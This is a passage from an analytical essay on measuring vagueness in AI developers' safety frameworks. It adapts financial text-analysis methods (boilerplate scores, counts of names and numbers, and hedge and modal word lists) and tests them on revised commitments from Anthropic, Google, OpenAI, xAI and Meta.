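Their study covers a 2019 reform that called for Japanese companies to describe risks specifically and in plain language. The typical risk section became about 60% longer, and companies carried over slightly less of the previous year's text. But the average boilerplate score barely changed, from 32.9% to 32.8%, so the longer sections were about as generic as the old ones.

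An invented example shows how much depends on the rule. Suppose four AI developers publish these very short frameworks:

| Developer | Text |
|---|---|
| A | We will evaluate each new model before release. We will report serious incidents to the relevant authorities within 72 hours. Our chief scientist can stop any training run without notice. |
| B | We will evaluate each model twice. We will report serious incidents to the relevant authorities within 72 hours. |
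| C | We will evaluate each system for dangerous skills. |
| D | Outside experts test our models. |

Developer A's framework has 30 words, in sentences of 8, 12 and 10 words. Its score ranges from 0% to 67%:

| Phrase length | Threshold | Sentences marked in A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four words | 75% (three developers) | First | 27% |
| Four words | 30% (two developers) | First and second | 67% |
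| Eight words | 75% (three developers) | None | 0% |
| Eight words | 30% (two developers) | Second | 40% |

The American rule (four words, 75%) marks one sentence because three developers begin a sentence with "We will evaluate each", although they finish it differently. The Japanese rule (eight words, 30%) marks another because two developers make the same promise in full. That promise has a 72-hour deadline, so it is the easiest one in the framework to check.

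### Boilerplate, liquidity and analysts

The American measure is adapted from one that Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, applied to 87,608 English-language annual reports from 42 countries outside the United States. They first flagged sentences containing a four-word phrase that appeared in at least 60% of the reports from the company's home country. Some of these phrases were harmless, such as "as a result of", and others came from regulations. The researchers therefore dropped any sentence with a phrase found in more than 80% of the country's reports, or in at least 75% of the reports from all countries. The median score was about 7%.

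The later study's definition has no such exclusion, so the two measures count largely different phrases, and the 29% and 7% figures are not comparable. Dyer and colleagues count a phrase found in 85% of reports as boilerplate, while Lang and Stice-Lawrence exclude any sentence that contains it. Only Lang and Stice-Lawrence can count a phrase found in 65% of a country's reports.

Lang and Stice-Lawrence also tested two stricter versions of their boilerplate measure. One excluded any sentence with an informative number, so the 72-hour promise in the example would not be marked as boilerplate. The other marked a sentence only if shared phrases and common function words made up at least 60% of it. Neither version changed their conclusions.

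The researchers combined boilerplate with the Fog index into a single score to see whether boilerplate mattered to investors. When a company's score rose, its shares later became harder to trade. The price stayed the same on more days, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Mutual funds also held less of the company, and fewer analysts followed it. A one-unit rise in the score was associated with about 0.5 fewer analysts, compared with an average of 5.4. The researchers attribute these results mainly to boilerplate and partly to the Fog index.

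The measure also responded to a change in accounting rules. In 2005 many countries required companies to adopt international accounting standards, which call for more substantive disclosure. Boilerplate at those companies fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to companies that never adopted the standards, and by 1.6 points in English-speaking countries.

Lang and Stice-Lawrence are cautious about cause and effect, and Chen and Li's *Discussion of “Textual analysis and international financial reporting”* (2015) examines other explanations for the findings. For example, a company that few analysts follow may have less reason to write a careful report. Even if boilerplate drives investors away, that would show that generic text is less useful to them, not that it is vague.

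### Predicting a document from other documents

With a threshold, each phrase counts as either shared or not. *The Information Content of IPO Prospectuses* (Hanley and Hoberg, 2010) avoids this by estimating how well other companies' documents predict the wording of a new one. It studies prospectuses, the documents in which companies describe themselves when they first sell shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO).

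Their method uses a regression to predict the words in each prospectus from the prospectuses of recent IPOs in general and past IPOs in the same industry. The more closely a prospectus follows these earlier ones, the more "standard content" it has. The differences between the predicted and actual wording make up its "informative content".

A word adds to informative content whether it appears more or less often than the regression predicts. For example, "litigation" adds to it if the regression predicts that it will make up 0.5% of the words and it makes up only 0.2%. This could mislead a study of safety frameworks, because a developer that stopped using the word "pause" while its competitors kept it would appear more informative.

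Underwriters, the banks that manage an IPO, set an initial price range and adjust it after hearing from investors. Prospectuses with more informative content had more accurate initial prices. A one-standard-deviation increase in informative content was also associated with about 8% less underpricing, the amount by which the shares rise when trading begins, while the same increase in standard content was associated with about 4% more.

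Hanley and Hoberg infer that informative content reflects work the company and its underwriter did before filing, and they found that it was associated with higher legal and audit fees. Companies whose prospectuses had more standard content were priced less accurately. This counts against another explanation they considered, that a standard prospectus simply describes an ordinary company, because such a company should be easier to price.

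Distinctive wording helped pricing on average, but the effect varied by subject. Text about accounting, strategy and valuation improved pricing, legal text made little difference, and marketing text made pricing less accurate.

Jeremy McClane studied prospectuses from 1996 to 2015 in *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019). On average, about 47% of their content was identical to that in prospectuses for other recent deals in the industry, according to the law firm Olshan's *Eye-Opening Study on the Use of Boilerplate in IPO Prospectuses*.

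### Copying in trade agreements

Treaties resemble safety frameworks more closely than prospectuses do, because treaties consist largely of commitments. Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, compared 211 trade agreements with earlier ones and counted any run of five or more matching words as shared. The median agreement took 69% of its text from a single earlier treaty. Requiring whole sentences to match lowered the average overlap by only about 10%, so most of the shared text was in whole sentences.

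Some of the copying was careless. Annexes to the 2008 agreement between Canada and Peru contain a "Schedule of Colombia", apparently because Canada was negotiating with Colombia at about the same time. Overlap was even higher in important substantive chapters, many of which governments copied word for word, according to the abstract of the published version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019).

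Reusing a clause saves drafting costs and helps governments predict how others will interpret it, as Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal point out in *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements*, so a much-copied clause may have a more settled meaning than a new one. They examined labour and environmental clauses across 348 agreements, again using five-word phrases, and concluded that governments copied mainly for efficiency. They found no consistent sign that powerful states were imposing their wording, whereas Allee and Elsig describe this in their abstract as one of the main sources of copying.

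Neither study tested whether copied clauses are more precise, and Peacock and colleagues describe the clauses they studied as general and imprecise. For example, two American agreements commit the parties to "strive to ensure" that their laws protect certain labour rights. The two clauses score 0.65 out of 1 for similarity, but readers could disagree about whether a government had kept that commitment. Whether a clause was copied is therefore weak evidence of whether it is precise or vague.

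### When standard wording helps readers

Dyer and colleagues leave open whether standard wording is useful, since it may make unusual disclosures easier to spot. If nine developers wrote "We will not release a model until its safeguards pass an outside test" and a tenth wrote "may not" instead of "will not", anyone comparing the ten would notice the weaker promise, which would be much harder to find if all ten had used their own words.

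Standard wording can also make companies easier to compare. Lang and Stice-Lawrence quote the US accounting standard-setter's explanation of comparability, that "like things must look alike and different things must look different". They measured how closely each report's vocabulary matched those of similar companies in its industry, and treated a close match as a good sign. Companies whose reports were longer and more like those of American peers tended to have more analysts following them and shares that were easier to trade. The study links this similarity to better results, although it links boilerplate, another kind of similarity, to worse ones.

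Shared wording can hide differences between companies. Two developers can publish the same sentence about testing when one has a large test team and the other has none. Peacock and colleagues add that an inadequate solution can stay in use as boilerplate because it is familiar. If the first few developers promise to act "promptly", later ones can copy the word and defend it as industry practice.

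This suggests that shared wording is useful in a framework's commitments if it is definite, but more worrying in a developer's account of its own models, tests and staff. Those accounts ought to differ between developers.

### Applying the measure to twelve developers

With only twelve developers, a phrase meets a 75% threshold if at least nine use it. Suppose exactly nine use the phrase "before we deploy a". If a thirteenth developer publishes a framework without it, the share falls to 69% and the phrase no longer meets the threshold. Those nine companies' scores can then fall even though their frameworks haven't changed.

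Early frameworks are even harder to score. In the autumn of 2023, Anthropic's was the only one in force, so every phrase in it appeared in every framework, and it would have scored 100% for boilerplate. Boilerplate would then have seemed to fall as soon as other developers published different frameworks.

The researcher can look for each phrase only in other companies' frameworks and keep the same set of companies throughout. Each company should count once, however many versions it has published. Otherwise, phrases that Anthropic repeats across its nine versions could look like industry boilerplate. Allee and Elsig's study found similar repetition in treaties, where the heaviest copying nearly always involved a country's own earlier treaties. Peacock and colleagues removed country names before matching, and developers' names should be removed too, because otherwise "Anthropic will publish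 a" and "OpenAI will publish a" would count as different phrases.

With so few companies, it is better to drop the threshold, list the shared phrases with the number of developers using each, and read the list.

Even a careful count of shared phrases would miss vague wording that only one developer uses. In the threshold pair, Google's later wording, "substantially accelerating from historical rates", is vaguer than the wording it replaced. It contains two four-word phrases, and it scores zero at the 75% threshold unless at least eight other developers use one of them.

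### Wording copied from a statute

Laws such as California's SB 53 give developers a common source to copy from, which can raise a framework's score without making its existing commitments any vaguer. Suppose 1,000 words of a 5,000-word framework are in sentences marked as containing shared wording, for a score of 20%. If the developer and eight others each add the same 500 words from the statute, the score rises to 1,500 out of 5,500, or 27%. The added text may even be among the most specific in the document, like the thirty-day deadline for publishing changes in Anthropic's compliance framework.

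Lang and Stice-Lawrence exclude very common phrases to filter out regulatory text, but this works poorly on a group this small. If the twelve developers form a single group, a statutory sentence counts as boilerplate when eight of them copy it but not when nine do. Under Dyer and colleagues' rule, it counts only once nine have copied it.

A simpler method is to compare each framework directly with the statute, mark the sentences that share a long phrase with it, and report them separately. Someone still has to read those sentences, because a developer that copies a statute also copies any vague terms in it. For example, a framework that repeats SB 53's undefined term "material modification" leaves readers to guess which changes qualify. If a developer added its own definition, the commitment would be more precise and the developer's boilerplate score would probably fall, since no other company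 would have the same text.

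## Counting names, numbers and dates

A boilerplate score depends on what other companies have written, so a sentence that nobody else uses can score well without containing anything definite. The specificity score measures detail more directly, as the density of names, numbers and dates in a text. The reasoning is that such details make a statement easier to check.

### How a program finds the details

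Researchers find these details with named-entity recognition, a technique for labelling words that refer to particular things, such as people, places and organisations. Dyer and colleagues used a free program, Stanford NLP Group's *Stanford Named Entity Recognizer (NER)*. Its developers trained it on texts in which people had marked the names, so that it learned which words and contexts tend to go with each label. For a new sentence, it chooses the most likely series of labels for all the words together, which helps it label "Washington" as a person in one sentence and a place in another.

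The score counts entities in seven categories: locations, people, organisations, amounts of money, percentages, dates and times. This invented sentence has 20 words: "In March 2025, Acme paid a testing laboratory in Nevada $2 million, or 40% of its whole budget for safety." It contains five entities (March 2025, Acme, Nevada, $2 million and 40%), so its score is 5/20 × 1,000, or 250 per 1,000 words.

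Dyer and colleagues also counted informative numbers, using a method Blankespoor published in 2016. It leaves out dates and section numbers. The Acme sentence has two informative numbers, or 100 per 1,000 words.

The median 10-K had about 51 entities and 18 informative numbers per 1,000 words. Half of all reports had between 42 and 60 entities and between 15 and 22 informative numbers. After controlling for company characteristics, Dyer and colleagues found that entities fell by about 0.74 per 1,000 words each year and informative numbers by 0.32, or about 13 entities and five numbers over the 17 years from 1996 to 2013. Companies that reported a loss also gave about two fewer entities and one fewer number per 1,000 words than otherwise similar companies, which fits the theory that managers write vaguely when they have bad news.

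These figures are not a benchmark for safety frameworks, which, unlike annual reports, don't have to recount a year of payments, dates and percentages.

Cleaning the text before counting entities can also distort the count. *In Search of Meaning* (2019), a review of computer-based text analysis in accounting and finance, lists removing proper nouns and converting words to lower case among common cleaning steps. Removing proper nouns first would delete many of the entities, and lower-casing would remove the capital letters that help the recogniser find names. The Stanford NLP Group offers separate models for text without normal capitals, but counting the entities before cleaning is simpler.

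### Scoring the three pairs

In the threshold pair, Google removed both "2x" and the 2020–2024 baseline, but each score counts only one of them. The specificity score counts the baseline, which is a date, but not "2x", which is neither an amount of money nor a percentage. The informative-numbers score counts "2x" but excludes dates. For the full sentence, both scores fall from 50 per 1,000 words to zero.

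Adding the two counts would give the right answer here, but it would count "$2 million" and "40%" twice in the Acme sentence. Using a wider set of categories is a better solution. The larger software package from Stanford NLP Group recognises twelve categories by default, including plain numbers and durations, but someone should check that it treats "2x" as a number.

Neither version of the safety-case pair contains names, numbers or dates, so the change from "will" to "may" leaves its score at zero on both measures. The quoted wording of the pause pair, the largest change of the three, also scores zero on both measures in both versions.

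The specificity score works better when a revision removes names. Zhu records a revision that replaced three named councils with "appropriate governance function". A recogniser should label each council as an organisation, so the count would fall by three. The revision also makes the commitment vaguer, because readers can no longer tell which body has to act.

### How investors and analysts respond to detail

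Dyer and colleagues took the specificity score from *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), by Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu. Hope, Hu and Lu scored the risk disclosures in nearly 15,000 10-Ks filed from 2006 to 2011, according to Kellogg Insight's *Investors Prefer It When Corporations Are Specific about the Risk They Face* (2017). When these disclosures were more specific, investors reacted more strongly and traded more in the short term, and analysts made more accurate forecasts.

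For example, a company might say that it relies on a limited number of customers, or name three customers that together account for 40% of its sales. The second version adds four entities. Hu explains the results by saying that such details help investors consider a wider range of risks.

The study found an association, which could have other causes. A company whose risks have just changed has more details to report, and its investors have more reason to trade, however it words the report.

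Hu also points out that detail can hurt a company by helping its competitors or making investors think it is too risky. A company may therefore describe its risks vaguely even if it understands them very well. AI developers have a similar reason to withhold some details, since a full description of how they protect their model weights would help thieves. So a low score for a framework's security section is weaker evidence of evasiveness than a low score for its commitments on testing.

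Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers write the disclosures themselves. In *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments*, Yoo and Tan (2025) varied how specific a disclosure was and whether it focused on the causes or the consequences of a risk. Specific details made participants more willing to invest when the disclosure focused on causes, but less willing when it focused on consequences.

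Yoo and Tan attribute this to "knowable uncertainty", roughly the feeling that someone with enough information could understand the risk. Details about causes strengthened that feeling, and details about consequences weakened it. A chipmaker, for example, might name the one factory whose closure would halt production, or state that a halt would cost $300 million in sales. Both statements are specific, but they could have opposite effects on investors.

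Investors' reactions are therefore a poor test of whether the score measures vagueness. Neither study ran a direct test, which would give one group a specific version of a commitment and another group a less specific version, then check whether people in the first group agreed with each other more often about which acts would break it.

### Errors in the count

Many names in a framework have no bearing on what the developer has promised. The full text of the earlier sentence in the pause pair has 40 words and begins "Anthropic's commitment to follow the ASL scheme". The company's name is its only entity, so the sentence scores 25 per 1,000 words. If Anthropic had written "Our commitment", the score would be zero. A developer could raise its score throughout a framework by replacing "we" with its own name.

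Names of AI models cause similar problems. The seven categories don't include products, so a recogniser may miss a model's name or label it as something else. It could label Anthropic's "Claude" as a person, for instance, because Claude is also a first name. Model names also tend to appear in accounts of past tests, which aren't commitments.

References to laws can also raise the score. Citing a section of the California code adds a place name and, unless the program excludes section numbers, a number. Developers have had more laws to cite in recent years, so their scores could rise even if their commitments stayed the same. Some recognisers, such as the one in Emory NLP's *Named Entity Recognition*, put named laws in a separate category, which makes them easier to exclude.

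Recognisers can also miss important details. The seven-category Stanford model was trained on two collections of 1990s news articles, which are unlike AI safety frameworks. xAI set its limit for dishonesty on the MASK test at "less than 1 out of 2", which fits none of the seven categories, although the equivalent "less than 50%" would have counted as a percentage. A program that counts numbers could instead overcount, finding two numbers in "1 out of 2" but one in "50%".

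Labels can look like numbers too. In the pause pair, the later sentence contains "ASL-3" twice, while the earlier one contains only "ASL". A crude program would count two added numbers, although "3" is only the name of a level.

Even if the program finds every detail correctly, it gives them all equal weight. In the threshold pair, "2x" was only an example, but it counts as much as a figure that would oblige Google to act. Zhu's coding rules distinguish the two. A list introduced by "including" is part of the commitment, so dropping an item is a material change. Anything after "e.g." or "such as" is illustrative, and changing it is material only if the rule changes too.

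The score also ignores the size of a number. Microsoft's switch from "six months" to "twelve months" left the count unchanged.

A sentence can also be definite without names or numbers. Anthropic's former promise that "we will delete model weights" scores zero, but an auditor with access to the company's systems could check whether Anthropic had kept it.

### Models that score whole sentences

Another approach, from computational linguistics, estimates how specific a whole sentence is. SpeciTeller, a model Li and Nenkova introduced in 2015, scores each sentence from 0 (general) to 1 (specific), as *Predicting Specificity in Classroom Discussion* (2019) explains.

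In principle, such a model can detect differences that don't involve names. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) describes a study in which annotators marked the words that made one sentence more specific than another. They marked "girls" as more specific than "children", although a recogniser would label neither word. In half the cases, the more specific sentence contained additional information. In a fifth of the pairs, the annotators could not trace the difference to particular words.

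SpeciTeller's scores are hard to interpret on their own. The classroom study sorted students' and teachers' remarks into low, medium and high specificity, and the cut-offs that worked best were 0.02 and 0.78, so a remark that scored 0.1 counted as medium. Researchers would need to find new cut-offs for safety frameworks, using sentences that people had rated.

SpeciTeller's developers trained it mainly on news, and such models often perform worse on other types of text. Ko and colleagues tried to solve this in *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction* (2018) with a model that adapts to a new type of text without human-labelled examples of it.

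D'Antonio, Townsend and Manias (2026), in *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation*, compared SpeciTeller with a later version of Ko's model on about 1.3 million sentences from Wikipedia and three sets of software documentation. Software documentation is probably closer in style to a safety framework than news is. The two models disagreed about which source was the most specific. The correlation between their rankings of the same sentences ranged from −0.07 (essentially no agreement) to 0.51. Filtering out untidy text and adjusting for sentence length did not resolve the disagreement. At least one of the models must be a poor guide to specificity in some of these texts.

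A second test was closer to comparing two versions of a commitment. D'Antonio and colleagues had two language models rewrite 60 technical sentences. For each sentence, the model was told to make it more specific, make it less specific or keep it about the same. The model wrote three versions, and SpeciTeller's scores determined which one was chosen. One of the researchers judged whether each version had changed as requested, without seeing the scores or the instruction.

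For rewrites by Google's Gemma model, choosing by score gave the requested result 83% of the time, and always taking the first version gave it 72% of the time. For rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 57% and 52%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, a sentence model might help a researcher decide which revised commitments to read first, but its average score for a whole framework would mean little.

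### Counting only the details in commitments

For a safety framework, it makes more sense to count details by hand, and only in the commitments and the definitions they depend on. In each matched pair of commitments, the researcher counts the details a reader would use to decide whether the developer had kept its promise, such as amounts, deadlines, baselines, named tests, and the people or bodies that must act. The researcher leaves out the developer's own name, references to laws, and labels such as "ASL-3", and records illustrations separately.

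The number of details per commitment is a better measure than the number per 1,000 words. If a company shortens a 20-word commitment to ten words and keeps its one deadline, the density doubles from 50 to 100 per 1,000 words, although the company has added no detail. Researchers can also report the share of commitments that have at least one detail, but in a short document a single commitment can noticeably change that share. Zhu identified 33 commitments in version 2.0 of Google's framework, so adding a detail to one that had none would raise the share by three percentage points.

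The table compares this count with the standard seven-category count, assuming that the recogniser makes no mistakes. The last row is an invented edit.

| Change | Seven-category count | Details in the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold pair | 1 to 0 | 1 to 0, plus one illustration removed |
| Safety-case pair | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 |
| Pause pair (full sentences) | 1 to 0 | 0 to 0 |
| Three named councils become "appropriate governance function" | 3 to 0 | 3 to 0 |
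| Microsoft's six months become twelve | No change | 1 to 1 |
| "1 out of 2" becomes "50%" | 0 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The hand count corrects the errors caused by Anthropic's name and xAI's notation, but it still misses the changes in the safety-case and pause pairs, as well as conditions that contain no name or number. D'Antonio and colleagues point out that adding when or why to restart a piece of software makes an instruction more specific, even if it refers to the same software. Similarly, "We will pause training until the safeguards are in place" is more specific than "We will pause training", but the count is zero for both.

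The count can rise even when a commitment becomes weaker. Below the headline sentence of the pause pair, Anthropic's 2024 policy adds that the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer "may approve the use of interim measures". If the researcher includes that paragraph, the new version gains two details, the officers. Naming them makes it clearer who can approve an alternative to the full safeguards, but it doesn't restore the broader commitment to pause.

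## Counting hedges, uncertainty words and weak modal verbs

A count of names and numbers misses the change from "will" to "may" in the safety-case pair, but other measures look for such words directly. A program compares each word in a document with a list of words that express doubt or soften a statement, then reports the matches as a share of the document's length. The best-known lists for annual reports come from Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*

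### Where the word lists come from

Many earlier studies had used the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, which sorts general English words into categories such as positive and negative. Its negative words include "tax", "cost", "liability", "board" and "vice". In an annual report these words usually describe ordinary business, and "vice" appears mostly in "vice-president". Loughran and McDonald tried the negative list on 50,115 10-Ks from 1994 to 2008 and found that 73.8% of the matches were words that are not normally negative in finance. In the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, the word "mine" alone made up over a quarter of the matches.

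The researchers therefore wrote their own lists. They went through every word that appeared in at least 5% of 10-Ks, judged how companies were most likely to use it, and added other forms of the words they chose. The uncertainty list had 285 words, such as "approximate", "depend" and "indefinite". They preferred long lists, partly because managers would find it harder to avoid all the words on them.

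For modal words, they started with the categories in a textbook on academic writing and added other terms that express levels of confidence. The weak list had 27 words, including "could", "might" and "possibly", and the strong list had 19, including "must", "will" and "always". The lists were meant to measure how confidently a company makes a statement, but in a safety framework it matters more how firmly the developer commits itself. "Will" and "may" are relevant to both confidence and commitment, while "highest", also on the strong list, is relevant only to confidence.

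The lists have changed since 2011. The uncertainty list had grown to 297 words by 2014, according to *Loughran and McDonald Sentiment Word Lists*, the documentation for a copy of the lists in the programming language R. The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* (2024) is the master file. It gives the year each word joined a category, with a minus sign if the researchers later removed the word, so a user can count the current entries.

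Copies of the lists differ, so they need checking before use. The documentation for one R package gives 68 strong modals and no weak ones, and a program using such a list would find no weak modals in any framework. Another R package, described in *Loughran and McDonald Sentiment Master Dictionary*, sorts modals into strong, moderate and weak. A study should therefore publish the exact list it used.

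### Turning matches into a score

The simplest score is the number of matches divided by the number of words. In the average 10-K in Loughran and McDonald's sample, 1.20% of the words were on the uncertainty list, 0.43% on the weak modal list and 0.26% on the strong one. Some words, such as "may", are on both the uncertainty and weak modal lists, so adding those scores would count them twice.

Loughran and McDonald recommend a weighted score, which reduces the influence of very common words. For each listed word that appears in a document, the weight is:

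weight = (1 + log tf) / (1 + log a) × log(N / df)

Here tf is the number of times the word appears in the document, a is the average count for the words in that document, N is the number of documents and df is the number that contain the word. The weighting helped with the Harvard list, whose misclassified words were often the most common ones. The unweighted Harvard score had no significant relationship with share returns after a filing, but the weighted score did.

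Plain counts are better for safety frameworks, because this weighting has the same drawback here as it does in a similarity score. If all twelve developers use "may", the last term is log(12/12), or zero, whereas if only three use "possibly", it is log(12/3), or about 1.4.

How a program prepares the text also affects the result. McDonald's *Stage Two Parsing for the LoughranMcDonald_MasterDictionary* defines a word as anything that appears in the master dictionary, so "2x" would not count towards a document's length. It adjusts for negation only before a positive word. A program that ignores capital letters could mistake the month May for a weak modal, which matters in a document with a dated changelog.

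### Scoring the three pairs

The table shows the number of matches in each version, based on the full sentences for the threshold and pause pairs and the quoted wording for the safety-case pair.

| Pair | Strong modals | Weak modals | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold pair | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 |
| Safety-case pair | 1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Pause pair | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1 |

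The lists detect the change from "will" to "may" in the safety-case pair. But they don't include "if deemed necessary", so the score would not have changed when Google dropped that phrase in version 3.1.

The count for the threshold pair doesn't change, although the later version dropped the figure and the baseline. Google also removed "can", which had made the threshold broader and is on neither modal list. Counting "can" as a mild hedge would make the result more misleading, because removing it would look like an improvement.

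In the pause pair, the strong modal count rises even though the commitment becomes much weaker, because "will" in the 2024 sentence ("we will act promptly") is on the strong list and "commit" in the 2023 sentence ("we commit to pause") is not. The uncertainty count correctly rises, but only because the 2024 sentence contains the word "risk".

### When "risk" is the subject

In *Word Embeddings-Based Uncertainty Detection in Financial Disclosures*, Theil, Štajner and Stuckenschmidt (2018) point out that the 297-word uncertainty list combines words that make a statement imprecise, such as "probably" and "somewhat", with words that refer to uncertainty in the world, such as "volatility" and "risk". A report full of the second kind may describe the company's problems very clearly.

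In a safety framework, "risk" names the subject rather than expressing uncertainty. If a 5,000-word framework uses "risk" or "risks" 150 times, those words alone give it an uncertainty score of 3%, two and a half times the average for a 10-K. Before scoring a framework, a researcher should check whether their version of the uncertainty word list includes "risk" and remove any forms of it.

Counting "risk" as an uncertainty word can produce the right answer for the wrong reason. In June 2026 xAI replaced its numerical limit for dishonesty on the MASK test with a general test of whether each "systemic risk" is acceptable. In the passages that Zhu matched, "risk" appears once before the change and four times after it, so the uncertainty count rises. The criterion did become vaguer, but this was because xAI removed the number, not because "risk" appears more often.

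### What "may" and "will" can mean

Even without "risk", the same modal verb can do quite different things in a framework.

| Wording | What it does | Standard count |
|---|---|---|
| Two officers "may approve the use of interim measures" (Anthropic, 2024) | Gives permission | Weak |
| Some capabilities "may require stronger safeguards" (Anthropic, version 2.2) | States a possibility | Weak |
| "We will delete model weights" (Anthropic, version 2.2) | Makes a promise | Strong |
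| Certain models "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" (OpenAI, 2025, in Zhu's summary) | States what to expect, and so creates an exemption | Strong |
| Security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed" (Anthropic's compliance framework) | Describes a standing practice | None |

The OpenAI wording concerns models that the company derives from one below its "High" capability threshold, for example by distilling or fine-tuning it. Zhu codes the new footnote as a weakening, but a program would count "will" as a sign of firmness. Zhu also treats a present-tense statement of practice as one of the strongest forms of commitment, but a program that counts modal verbs would miss it because it contains none.

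The program counts "may" as a weak modal even when it is part of a strict rule, as in the invented example "Staff may not copy model weights".

These ambiguities affect comparisons between versions. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to maintain a list of capabilities that "may require stronger safeguards" than its ASL-2 level provided, and said these "could pose serious risks". Version 3.0 dropped the passage, and Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of the revision. The deletion removes two weak modals and three uncertainty words, so the framework looks firmer by both measures even though Anthropic removed a promise.

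The lists omit many phrases that loosen commitments. The master dictionary lists single words, and its base dictionary contains no phrases, according to Notre Dame's description, so the master dictionary has no entry for "as appropriate", "where feasible" or "at our discretion". Adding "appropriate" would also catch harmless uses, such as "the appropriate regulator".

### What hedge counts predict in finance

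Loughran and McDonald tested their word lists against stock returns over the four trading days starting on each 10-K's filing date. After controls for size, industry and other characteristics, returns were lower for companies with a higher share of uncertainty words, weak modals or strong modals. A one-standard-deviation increase in strong modals went with an estimated return about 0.16 percentage points lower, compared with about 0.13 points for weak modals. Because strong modals also went with lower returns, the weak-modal result may not mean that investors dislike hedging.

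Strong modals such as "will" and weak modals such as "may" also both predicted more volatile share prices over the following year. If the two lists measured opposite ends of a scale from firm to hedged, they should have predicted opposite effects. A likely explanation is that companies with uncertain futures write more about the future, and statements about the future often use "will" or "may". A 10-K can use "will" to forecast a problem, as in "we will need additional capital".

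Companies that used more strong modals were also more likely to disclose a serious weakness in their financial controls within 18 months. Of the 17,143 filings, 708 came from companies that made such a disclosure. The share of weak modals was not significantly associated with disclosure.

The lists have also had some success with new share issues. Loughran and McDonald (2013), in *IPO first-day returns, offer price revisions, volatility, and form S-1 language*, studied the first document that a US company files before an IPO. When this document had more uncertain text, the offer price moved further from the initial estimate, and the shares rose more on the first day of trading and were more volatile afterwards. Loughran and McDonald argue that less definite language makes a company harder to value. *Uncertainty and IPO initial returns* (2019), a study of 1,320 Chinese prospectuses from 2007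 to 2016, also found that uncertain or negative language was associated with first-day returns and later volatility.

Lenders also seem to respond to this kind of language. *Annual Report Readability, Tone Ambiguity, and the Cost of Borrowing* (Ertugrul, Lei and colleagues, 2017) found that companies with more uncertainty words and weak modals in their 10-Ks had stricter loan terms and were more likely to see their share prices crash later. The researchers suggest that managers used ambiguous language to hold back information.

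This is plausible, but a company with an uncertain future has honest reasons to write "may" and "depend", and lenders have good reasons to be strict with it. None of these results separates evasive wording from an accurate description of a risky business. The results also concern descriptions, where "may" can warn of a danger, as in "we may lose our largest customer". In a safety framework's "we may update the safety case", the same word leaves the developer free to decide whether to act.

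### Methods that take account of context

Some researchers have people label whole sentences as certain or uncertain and then train a program to reproduce the labels, as Theil and colleagues did for 10-Ks. Two annotators first labelled the same 100 sentences, and their agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One sentence they disagreed about mentioned a risk but described it clearly, saying that a company was "subject to interest rate risk" and explaining why.

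One annotator then labelled 900 more sentences, which gave 130 uncertain sentences out of 1,000. A classifier that used the words on the uncertainty list found about 64 of the 130 (49%) and wrongly marked about 34 others, so 65% of the sentences it marked as uncertain were correct. Its overall accuracy was just under 90%, compared with 87% for calling every sentence certain.

Theil and colleagues improved the classifier by adding words that appear in 10-Ks in similar contexts to its existing uncertainty words. Opposites often appear in similar contexts too, so the technique suggested "certainly" as a match for "probably". After an expert removed unsuitable words, the classifier found 56% of the uncertain sentences, and 67% of the sentences it marked were actually uncertain. These error rates are still too high for assessing a framework with a few dozen commitments.

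A vagueness lexicon lists words whose meaning has no clear boundary, which is closer to the property that matters here. VAGO, a tool developed by Benjamin Icard, Paul Égré and other researchers in France, sorts such words into four types: approximation ("roughly"), generality ("some"), degree ("tall") and judgements that combine several criteria ("beautiful"). "Acceptable", in the later version of the pause pair, would fit the last type, and the uncertainty list misses it. But a vagueness lexicon would probably miss the change in the threshold pair, because "substantially", a word of degree, appears in both versions.

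Sentences that contain the same hedge can also differ in how specific their context makes them. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to grade what UK-listed companies write about AI. Their example of boilerplate is "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". They place "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" one grade higher because it identifies a specific area of risk. Both sentences contain one "may", so they have the same count of weak modals.

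### Counting hedges only in commitments

For a safety framework, a researcher can avoid most of these errors by counting hedges by hand in the matched commitments. The steps are:

1. Find the verb that governs what the developer itself will do, and ignore modals that describe models, dangers or other people.
2. Record the verb as strong ("must", "will", "commit to" or a present-tense practice) or weak ("may", "could" or "might"). Keep forms in between, such as "aim to", in a separate column.
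3. Record any phrase that gives the developer discretion or an exception, such as "where feasible", "if deemed necessary" or "unless". Use the same list of phrases for both versions, and go back to the earlier version whenever the later one suggests a new phrase.
4. Report the number of strong commitments, weak commitments and qualifying phrases separately.

The third step detects changes outside the main verb. In its 2025 framework, Meta said it "will not release" a model externally if it reached the high-risk threshold. In the 2026 version, Meta says it "will not deploy the model externally unless" it has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Both versions have one strong modal, but the 2026 version has an exception.

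A single figure, such as the percentage of commitments that are weak, would hide important differences. Suppose a framework has 40 strong commitments and 10 weak ones, so 20% are weak. If the developer deletes ten strong commitments, the share rises to 25%. If it instead keeps all 40 and adds ten optional practices, the share rises to 33%. The second revision looks worse, although it keeps every strong commitment. Separate counts of strong and weak commitments show which revision the developer made.

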